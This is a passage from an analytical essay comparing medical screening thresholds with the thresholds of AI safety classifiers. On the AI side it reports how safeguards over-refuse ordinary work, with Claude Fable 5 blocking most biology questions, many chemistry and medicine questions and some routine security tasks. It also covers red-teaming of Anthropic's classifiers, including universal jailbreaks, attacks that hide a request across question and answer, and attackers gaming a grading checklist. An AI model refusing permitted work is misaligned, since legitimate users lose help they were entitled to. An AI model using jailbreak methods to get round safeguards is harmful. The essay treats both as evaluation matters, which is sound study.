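In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that the cut-off would fall to 80, with the national roll-out due to finish by March 2028. Lincolnshire was in the first wave and planned to start in April, according to United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026). The phasing gives screening centres time to recruit staff, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive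 bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026). Scotland has used 80 from the start and Wales had already lowered its cut-off to 80, but Northern Ireland was still using 120 in January 2026. Cut-offs vary much more worldwide. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* finds some as low as 8.5 in Belgium and attributes the differences essentially to colonoscopy capacity.

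Whyte and Sun predicted what each cut-off would mean for England in a year, using the 2025 population:

| Cut-off (µg/g) | Positive tests | Colonoscopies | Cancers found | High-risk polyps found | Bleeds and perforations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 102,551 | 118,588 | 6,292 | 7,499 | 133 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 161,393 | 6,955 | 9,516 | 182 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 455,233 | 12,088 | 28,369 | 511 |

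Lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 would find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps a year, but it would also require about 43,000 more colonoscopies and cause 49 more serious complications. A cut-off of 20 would require nearly four times as many colonoscopies as 120. In the long run, Whyte and Sun expect a cut-off of 80 to prevent 867 deaths a year and a cut-off of 20 to prevent about 3,700.

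The national forecast of additional cancers is uncertain because it depends on a difference of four cancers in the same 2014 pilot. Whyte and Sun took the 11% increase from a version of the pilot data in which a cut-off of 80 would have found 42 cancers and a cut-off of 120 would have found 38, with both numbers interpolated from neighbouring cut-offs. In the cleaned data that Li and colleagues used, the numbers were 53 and 43, an increase of 23%. Whyte and Sun acknowledge that the small number of cancers in the pilot makes their predictions considerably uncertain. An AI developer who compares two thresholds on a test set with a few dozen harmful conversations will have the same problem, even if the set also contains thousands of harmless ones.

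Counting detections can also hide the benefit of a programme that prevents the disease. Once everyone has had regular tests since age 50, Whyte and Sun expect screening to find 3,686 cancers a year with a cut-off of 120 and 3,709 with a cut-off of 20. The numbers are almost equal because doctors remove more polyps with the lower cut-off, which leaves fewer cancers to find.

The cut-off a health service has the capacity for can be very different from the one its values support. Li and colleagues estimated that people with readings between 80 and 119 had about a 3.5% chance of cancer. By the threshold rule in the previous section, refusing them a colonoscopy makes sense only if missing a cancer is less than about 27 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The economists' preference for a cut-off of 20 implies a much higher ratio. The committee's documents give both the cut-off it wanted and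 the one the health service could staff.

Li and colleagues suggest making more use of the test's numerical result. A programme could invite people with middling readings back sooner or offer them a different examination, rather than treating 119 as negative and 120 as positive. This would be a tiered response like those described for chatbots, with an earlier repeat test as the milder action.

### Recall rates and overdiagnosis in breast screening

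A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The test doesn't produce a single number, so the threshold depends on the radiologist's judgment. Screening programmes control it indirectly by monitoring the share of women recalled. The American College of Radiology's benchmark is a recall rate of 5 to 12%. The lower limit is useful because a radiologist who recalls hardly anyone is probably missing cancers. English standards have set upper limits of 10% for a woman's first screen and 7% for later ones.

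Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared the United States with Britain in 2003 and found that American recall rates were about twice as high but cancer detection rates were similar, so the additional recalls seem to have had little benefit. Suggested reasons for the difference include the British practice of having two radiologists read each image and American doctors' fear of lawsuits over missed cancers. That fear would be an example of the bias in *Helling v. Carey*, where only the patient with the missed disease was in court. False alarms also accumulate with repeated screening. About half of American women who have a mammogram every year for ten years are recalled at least once because of a false alarm. Most need only more images, but some have a biopsy, and the wait for results can be frightening.

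Overdiagnosis is a separate harm, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms and the patient has unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. An independent British panel under Michael Marmot estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnose 129 women. Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely, partly because nobody can tell which of the treated women would have stayed well without treatment.

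A woman is overdiagnosed when screening finds a real tumour that would never have harmed her. This counts as a correct detection, so a more accurate test does not solve overdiagnosis. The remedy is a gentler response, such as monitoring a small tumour before operating. A comparable harm can occur when a classifier correctly flags a passing wish to be dead and the company sends the police to someone who would have been fine.

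### Predicting suicide

Suicide is much rarer than bowel cancer. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Even among psychiatric patients, predictions have mostly been false alarms. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which Alex Pokorny tried to predict which patients would kill themselves. He was wrong in 96.3% of his high-risk predictions, and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients he had classed as low-risk. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a later analysis of 365 long-term studies, which found that prediction had not improved in 50 years and that individual risk factors did only marginally better than chance.

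Researchers hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of factors from medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.80, which means that if one person who will die by suicide and one who will not are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher score at least 80% of the time. Yet because suicide is rare, most of the models had a precision of 1% or less for death by suicide, so at least 99% of the people they flagged did not die by suicide.

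*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that, in American mental health clinics, visits with risk scores in the top 5% accounted for 48% of later suicides and 43% of attempts. Within 90 days, 5.4% of the patients with those scores attempted suicide and 0.26%, or about one in 385, died by suicide.

The most recent large review is by Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They pooled 53 studies containing 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, the results were:

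| Outcome | Base rate in a year | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide | 0.7% | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 2.1% | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Either | 1.6% | 46% | 7% | 9% |

At the rates in the first row, 70 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide. The model flags about 32 of them and misses the other 38. It also flags 497 patients who will not die by suicide.

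Results looked much better, with a recall of 82% for self-harm, in studies that instead compared patients who had harmed themselves with a selected group who had not. Spittal and colleagues explain that this design overestimates accuracy. Cases often make up half of such a sample, so precision looks high for the same reason as it does on a classifier test set in which half the examples are harmful. The research was also of poor quality, with only three of the 53 studies having a low risk of bias.

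To compare the models across populations, Spittal and colleagues use the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. It gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

The pooled likelihood ratios were between about 6 and 10. With a ratio of 10, a flag raises the probability of suicide in the general population from 0.01% to 0.1%. Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, it raises the probability of suicide from 2% to 17% and of repeated self-harm from 16% to 66%. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They judge that the models meet one of the 12 principles in a modern version of the Wilson and Jungner list and partly meet another.

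They stress that the models classify more than half of the people who later die or harm themselves as low-risk. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the recall of 45% partly reflects a choice of threshold. Where a study reported several thresholds, they took the one that flags the top 5% of patients, because researchers commonly use it. The low likelihood ratios are better evidence of the models' quality.

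### The accuracy that a given response requires

Whether 6% precision is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate prediction would need to be for each of two treatments to be cost-effective. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, among whom about 15 in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Everyone flagged would have a short appointment costing $76. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 and reduces suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioural therapy costs $1,088 and reduces them by 53%. The researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for $150,000 or less.

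| | Phone follow-up | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall needed at a 5% false-positive rate | 17% | 36% |
| Precision needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

A flag for phone follow-up could therefore be worthwhile even if only one in about 1,400 of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. As a rough calculation, if 1,000 people were flagged at a precision of 0.8%, eight of them would attempt suicide without follow-up. Phone follow-up would prevent about 1.4 of those attempts and cost $172,000 including the appointments, or about $126,000 per attempt prevented. Therapy at a precision of 1.7% would cost about $130,000 per attempt prevented, allowing for the tenth of patients who decline it. Therapy costs more per person, so it needs a more precise flag to give the same value for money.

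Several existing prediction models exceed these requirements, and Ross and colleagues thought they might deserve trials in practice. But the results are uncertain, and the recall needed for phone follow-up could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Some key figures, including the share of patients who accept each treatment, came from trials with military personnel who had already thought about or attempted suicide. People identified by an algorithm from a doctor's records may be less willing to accept treatment. Ross and colleagues' model also left out any loss of wellbeing for people flagged by mistake, which is reasonable for a phone call but would not be for involuntary hospitalization.

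*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports a similar result for OxMIS, a tool that estimates the probability of suicide in people with severe mental illness. In English specialist care, acting on a risk of 1% or more could save money and slightly improve patients' health. According to the article, frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore the tool.

Spittal and colleagues object that at thresholds this high, most people who need help would not get it. They would rather offer a full needs assessment and effective treatment to every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. They disagree with Ross and colleagues less than it appears, because the two teams have different patients in mind. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm return within a year after harming themselves again. In the pooled figures, patients whom a model classes as low-risk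 still have about a 10% chance of doing so. If phone follow-up is worth offering at a risk near 1%, all of these patients qualify, and the model's score cannot change the decision. In primary care, where the average risk is far lower, a doctor cannot offer therapy to everyone, and a weak model may still help to decide who gets it.

Official advice in the United States differs between settings too. In its 2023 statement on adults, the US Preventive Services Task Force neither recommended nor advised against screening for suicide risk in primary care, because it found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. It did recommend screening adults for depression, for which it found better evidence that detection leads to helpful treatment. Spittal and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural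 health services about suicidal thoughts. The base rate is higher among those patients, and staff who can respond are already present.

### REACH VET and the top 0.1%

The US Veterans Health Administration has used a suicide-prediction model nationally since 2017. Its programme, REACH VET, scores every recent patient each month and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. A coordinator then alerts each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may offer a safety plan or closer follow-up (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*).

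A fixed fraction makes the workload predictable, at about 6,300 patients a month. It also makes the cut-off differ between facilities, so the same score might lead to a phone call in one city but not in another.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the model to about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the following 30 days, and the model had flagged only 3.4 of them. It missed 98.1% of the deaths, and its precision was 0.054%. When the researchers also counted suicide attempts, precision rose to 5.2%, but the model still missed 85.5% of cases.

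The low precision is mostly due to the base rate. Even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2.8%, because the 6,300 people it flagged would include all 180 or so who died and about 6,100 others. The low recall is due more to the size of the flagged group. A programme that flagged the top 5% of these patients might catch far more of the deaths, but it would have to contact more than 310,000 people a month.

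McCarthy and colleagues evaluated whether the programme helped by comparing flagged patients with patients just below the cut-off, and with patients from 2014 and 2015 whom the model would have flagged if the programme had existed. They needed these comparisons because people tend to be flagged at their worst moments and often improve afterwards anyway. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt from the six months before the flag to the six months after it.

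| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| With the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Attempts fell by 10 points among patients in the programme, but they had also fallen by 7 points among similar patients when there was no programme, so crediting the programme with the whole fall would overstate its effect. The improvement over the comparison groups was 2 points, or 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. Patients in the programme also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The programme had no detectable effect on deaths.

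Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again detected no effect on deaths. They estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at 24 months, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. The study had about 266,000 observations, so it cannot show that the programme fails to save lives. A chatbot company is unlikely to prove that a change of threshold prevented suicides, and will have to rely on intermediate outcomes such as whether users contact a crisis line.

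Clinicians also reached fewer people than the model flagged. In December 2018, they tried to contact 86% of the flagged patients and succeeded with 71% of those, or about 61% of all flagged patients. Similarly, in bowel screening in 2023, about 24% of the people with a positive test did not attend a follow-up procedure. When a company estimates the benefit of a detection, it should account for users who ignore the notice or close the app.

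### Applying medical evidence to chatbots

A chatbot company could explain a compromise on its threshold the way the UK National Screening Committee explains its own. It could record the threshold it would choose with unlimited reviewers, the threshold it can staff now, and a date for moving from the second to the first. Limited capacity is a weaker excuse for a company, which decides how many reviewers to employ, than for a health service waiting for trained specialists. It does not justify withholding an automatic crisis notice, which needs no staff.

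A company cannot excuse a chatbot classifier's high miss rate by pointing to the poor accuracy of suicide prediction, because the two tasks differ. A law such as New York's requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts that a user has expressed, and the evidence for those is in the conversation. A trained reader can check a flag the same day, though readers will disagree about borderline remarks. Predicting a suicide means forecasting an act that may depend on events that have not happened yet. Setting A in the chatbot example has a likelihood ratio of 80, compared with 6 to 10 for the clinical models, but that setting is invented, and controlled tests are needed to show whether real classifiers do better or worse.

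The clinical evidence becomes relevant again when the company responds as if the user is about to act. Among American outpatients who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day on a standard depression questionnaire, about 4% attempted suicide within a year. If the same were true of the 1,600 people correctly flagged each week at setting A, about 64 of them would attempt suicide in the following year, out of 11,580 people flagged. That is a precision of about 0.6%, slightly below what Ross and colleagues required for a phone call, and a police visit can do far more harm than a phone call. More than a third of the suicidal acts in the month after the questionnaire were by people who had reported no such thoughts, so even a classifier that caught every expressed thought would miss them.

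Patients usually agree to be screened. In England, around three in ten people aged 60 to 74 don't return the bowel-screening kit, and those who do can still refuse a colonoscopy. Chatbot users normally can't opt out of a safety classifier, and under a law like New York's, an operator could hardly let vulnerable users switch it off. REACH VET also scores patients' records without waiting for them to volunteer, but the person who calls them is from a health service that already treats them. Without individual consent, a company has more reason to keep its first response mild and to let users decline anything further.

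A bowel cancer that one screening test misses may be found by the next, two years later. If each test had an independent 48% chance of finding a cancer, two tests would find 73% of cancers and three would find 86%. Whyte and colleagues assumed independence in their main analysis, but every test may miss a cancer that bleeds little. When they assumed that recall was 25% lower at repeat tests, the estimated health benefit fell by about 15%. A chatbot classifier has many more chances to detect risk, sometimes dozens in an evening, but its mistakes are also likely to repeat. If it doesn't recognise a user's slang for suicide in the first message, it will probably miss it in the tenth. A company therefore cannot calculate the classifier's recall per user by multiplying the miss rates for single messages.

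Finally, chatbot users who dislike what follows a flag can change what they write to avoid one, but a tumour's bleeding does not depend on the screening cut-off. Suppose that a company running at setting A starts calling the police about flagged users, and a quarter of the users with suicidal thoughts begin to disguise them well enough to escape detection. Recall falls from 80% to 60%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. A test on old conversations would still show 80%. A chatbot company therefore has to measure recall again whenever it makes its response to flags harsher, whereas bowel-screening planners can estimate recall at each cut-off before deciding how to respond.

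## Controlled tests of AI safety classifiers

In a controlled test, a developer runs a classifier at a fixed threshold on examples whose correct labels are known, then counts the misses and false alarms. Some of the fullest published results concern weapons rather than suicide, because Anthropic has described in detail the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. The harms are very different, but the developer faces the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms in both cases.

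### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude already refuses most such requests when users make them openly. The researchers worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. They worried especially about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly every question in a field, because a beginner trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

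One classifier reads the user's message, and another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. The second updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. Both classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes by following a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and allow. The chemical weapons version, for example, lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed.

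Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got ten forbidden questions answered. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as that model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten questions, although nine got answers to more than six.

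The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. At that false-alarm rate, resistance to attack is weak evidence that a classifier is good, since one that refused everything would resist every attack. Results for an improved version covering the same weapons are more useful because it refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude without classifiers, 0.5% of the time against the prototype, and even less often against the improved version. Both kinds of error fell, so the classifiers themselves must have improved. But nobody had yet designed attacks against the new version, so its result may overstate its resistance.

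Red-teaming tests the whole system, including parts that a test of the classifier alone would leave out. In one case, a software error let Claude write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and the resulting report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also think many of the highest-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores imply, because attackers had learned to earn points on the grading checklist.

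### How the researchers set the threshold

For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false alarms:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations;
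- a rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with the cap on false alarms instead of misses. The paper limits false alarms to avoid frustrating legitimate users, which explains why there should be a limit but not why it should be 0.5 points rather than 0.1 or 2.

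The researchers then tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of types that had not appeared in training. Claude alone refused 14% of them, and Claude with the classifiers refused 95%. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because this number is small, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

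The classifiers stopped about 94% of the attacks that Claude alone would have answered. Dividing that by 0.38% gives a likelihood ratio of about 250, compared with 6 to 10 for the suicide-prediction models in the previous section and 80 for the invented setting A. The comparison is rough and somewhat favours the classifiers, since the attacks were artificial and real attackers may do better. But it supports the view that recognising what someone has written is much easier than predicting their behaviour.

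Even with a likelihood ratio of 250, most alarms are false when harm is rare enough. If users seek help with a chemical weapon in one conversation in 100,000, then in a million conversations the classifiers would catch about nine of the ten harmful ones and refuse about 3,800 harmless ones. Using the classifiers would be better than using none only if missing a harmful conversation were more than about 400 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would accept that ratio for chemical weapons, particularly because a false alarm leads only to a refusal to answer.

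### Students and specialists

The average is 0.38%, but rates differ widely between users. On harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the chemical-weapons classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.50%. The rate was 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions designed to be hard to answer even with a search engine. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary users' conversations about chemistry from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself.

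A 26% refusal rate makes the service close to unusable for a working chemist. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten GPQA-level questions a day would have about a 95% chance of at least one refusal, and a student who asked ten MMLU questions would have a 14% chance. Specialists are too few to affect the average much. If one conversation in 200 were at the GPQA level, those conversations would add 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

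Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions while stopping the same share of attacks, which supports their explanation. Some of the gap may be harder to remove, because the knowledge a weapon-maker needs overlaps more with a professional's work than with a school syllabus.

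The threshold rule could not have prevented the problem, because none of its three limits covered specialists. A developer could add a fourth limit for questions at the GPQA level and accept lower recall in return. A developer could also treat verified specialists differently. Anthropic has since set up a programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. The programme in effect sets a separate operating point for a group that is much more likely to have legitimate reasons for asking.

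A suicide classifier could have the same weakness. Crisis counsellors, bereaved relatives and psychology students all write about suicide much as a user in danger would, and a sample of general traffic would contain few of their messages.

### The two-stage cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for new ways around the older design. They found that attackers could disguise a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. They therefore replaced the older design's two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation.

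To reduce computation, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because users never notice them.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer, so it requires almost no extra computation. Anthropic tried the system on live traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

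Each stage needs its own threshold. In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from past red-teaming, which limits misses. They set the second so that the slower classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which limits false alarms. The system catches a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so the second stage cannot make up for misses at the first. If the first stage caught 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 93%.

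Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
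| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, a sevenfold difference in false alarms, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two papers used different constitutions, thresholds and samples of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues built their own copy of the older design, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that copy, and two of the other designs refuse less than the final system.

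The evidence on resistance to attack is also weaker than it appears from the rates. One serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries is about a quarter of the older design's rate, but with only one event, the true rate could be higher than the older design's. Anthropic also changed the test conditions between campaigns by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and guarding different models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final campaign, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find some that worked against the two-stage cascade without the probe.

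These uncertainties cannot explain such a large drop in the computing required. The drop also strengthens the argument from *Gates v. Jensen* for a second test in borderline cases, because a company needs to run the slower model on only one exchange in 18 and can screen the rest with very little computing.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built another classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

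Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of prompts it labelled wrongly were all harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful, whereas almost no prompts in real traffic are.

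If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. No false alarms among 80 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 3.6%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the sample is too small to establish that. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

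The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its live traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red-teamers did not know the classifier was running, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts they wrote or how many the classifier missed.

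Anthropic says that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between blocking coursework and helping bad actors, but doesn't explain how it chose the threshold or why a miss rate of about 5% is acceptable for nuclear weapons.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic chose a far lower threshold for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), a weaker Claude model, Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious.

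Anthropic calls the setting a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

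This argument is persuasive as a case for releasing Fable 5 with broad safeguards. A false alarm leaves a biologist almost no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, since a weaker model would have been the only choice anyway. But the argument doesn't show whether the safeguards were too broad. To judge that, Anthropic would have needed to compare them with a narrower classifier, which would have let the biologist get the better answer, and estimate how many dangerous requests it would also let through.

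An outside test measured how broad they were. For seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43, or 36%:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
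| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The safeguards blocked four more questions in high-school biology than in virology, which seconds0 emphasizes, but with 15 questions in each subject that gap could easily be chance. The block rates in biology, chemistry and medicine are too high to be chance. Anthropic's later explanation shows that it intended to block nearly all of biology, though the tester had called the high rates a misfire.

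The first Constitutional Classifiers flagged 1.50% of MMLU chemistry questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 60% of a small sample from the same collection. Anthropic had decided to block much more of the subject because Fable 5 was more capable than earlier models.

The test produced no false alarms in cybersecurity, but professionals complained of many. SC Media quotes an IBM researcher who said Fable 5 rejected innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, and another specialist who found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. The test result and the complaints may both be right, because the MMLU questions cover facts about security, while the professionals were asking the model to do tasks. A test set made only of exam questions would have missed these false alarms.

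Switching to a weaker model is milder than refusing, but it still reduces performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If the diverted tasks were about as hard as the others, each diversion reduced the chance of success by about five percentage points.

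In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results should now go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses.

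Other reports also show a fall in false alarms. The commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifier trigger rate on one benchmark dropped from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5, a later model. According to Anthropic, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates by September. When the company blocks a request before the model has written anything, it charges the user only if the request is in one of those categories. This is sensible because users pay for such false alarms only where they are rarer, though the company does not give the rates.

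### The cybersecurity figures for Fable 5.1

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" the company's test of recall, meaning they flag essentially every harmful example in it. A classifier that catches everything in the test at its current threshold might also do so at a somewhat higher one, in which case the test could not show which threshold misses more real attacks. A developer choosing between thresholds needs harder examples, including some that the classifier fails to flag.

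Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less traffic than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, on ordinary defensive work such as patching known flaws. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, so a harmful request that the classifier misses could do more damage.

For requests to find vulnerabilities, part of the change came from a new definition of what to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers' work. Blocking a request to check source code was correct under Fable 5's policy but is now a false alarm. The difference in block rates between the two models therefore reflects both a change in accuracy and a change in what Anthropic wants to block.

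The vulnerability test also has a selection problem. Anthropic drew its examples, which a language model graded, from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the sample could not include harmful requests that the probes missed. The English bowel-cancer pilot had a similar gap below its lowest cut-off.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker obtained useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. Two other outside firms each sent more than 6,500 requests and found neither a universal jailbreak nor a way to make Fable 5.1 produce a complete attack by itself.

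### Self-harm and child safety

For suicide and child safety, Anthropic's system cards report how well the model itself responds to test conversations. The tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, were run with production safeguards such as live monitoring turned off, so the figures do not give the recall of the classifier that triggers the crisis banner on Claude.ai. The table shows results for the model with and without Claude.ai's standing instructions.

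| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Bare model | On Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm: safe answers to single risky messages | 99.28% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm: refusals of harmless messages | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| Suicide and self-harm: long conversations handled well throughout | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Child safety: safe answers to single harmful messages | 100% | 100% |
| Child safety: refusals of harmless messages | 0.15% | 0.19% |
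| Child safety: long conversations handled well throughout | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |

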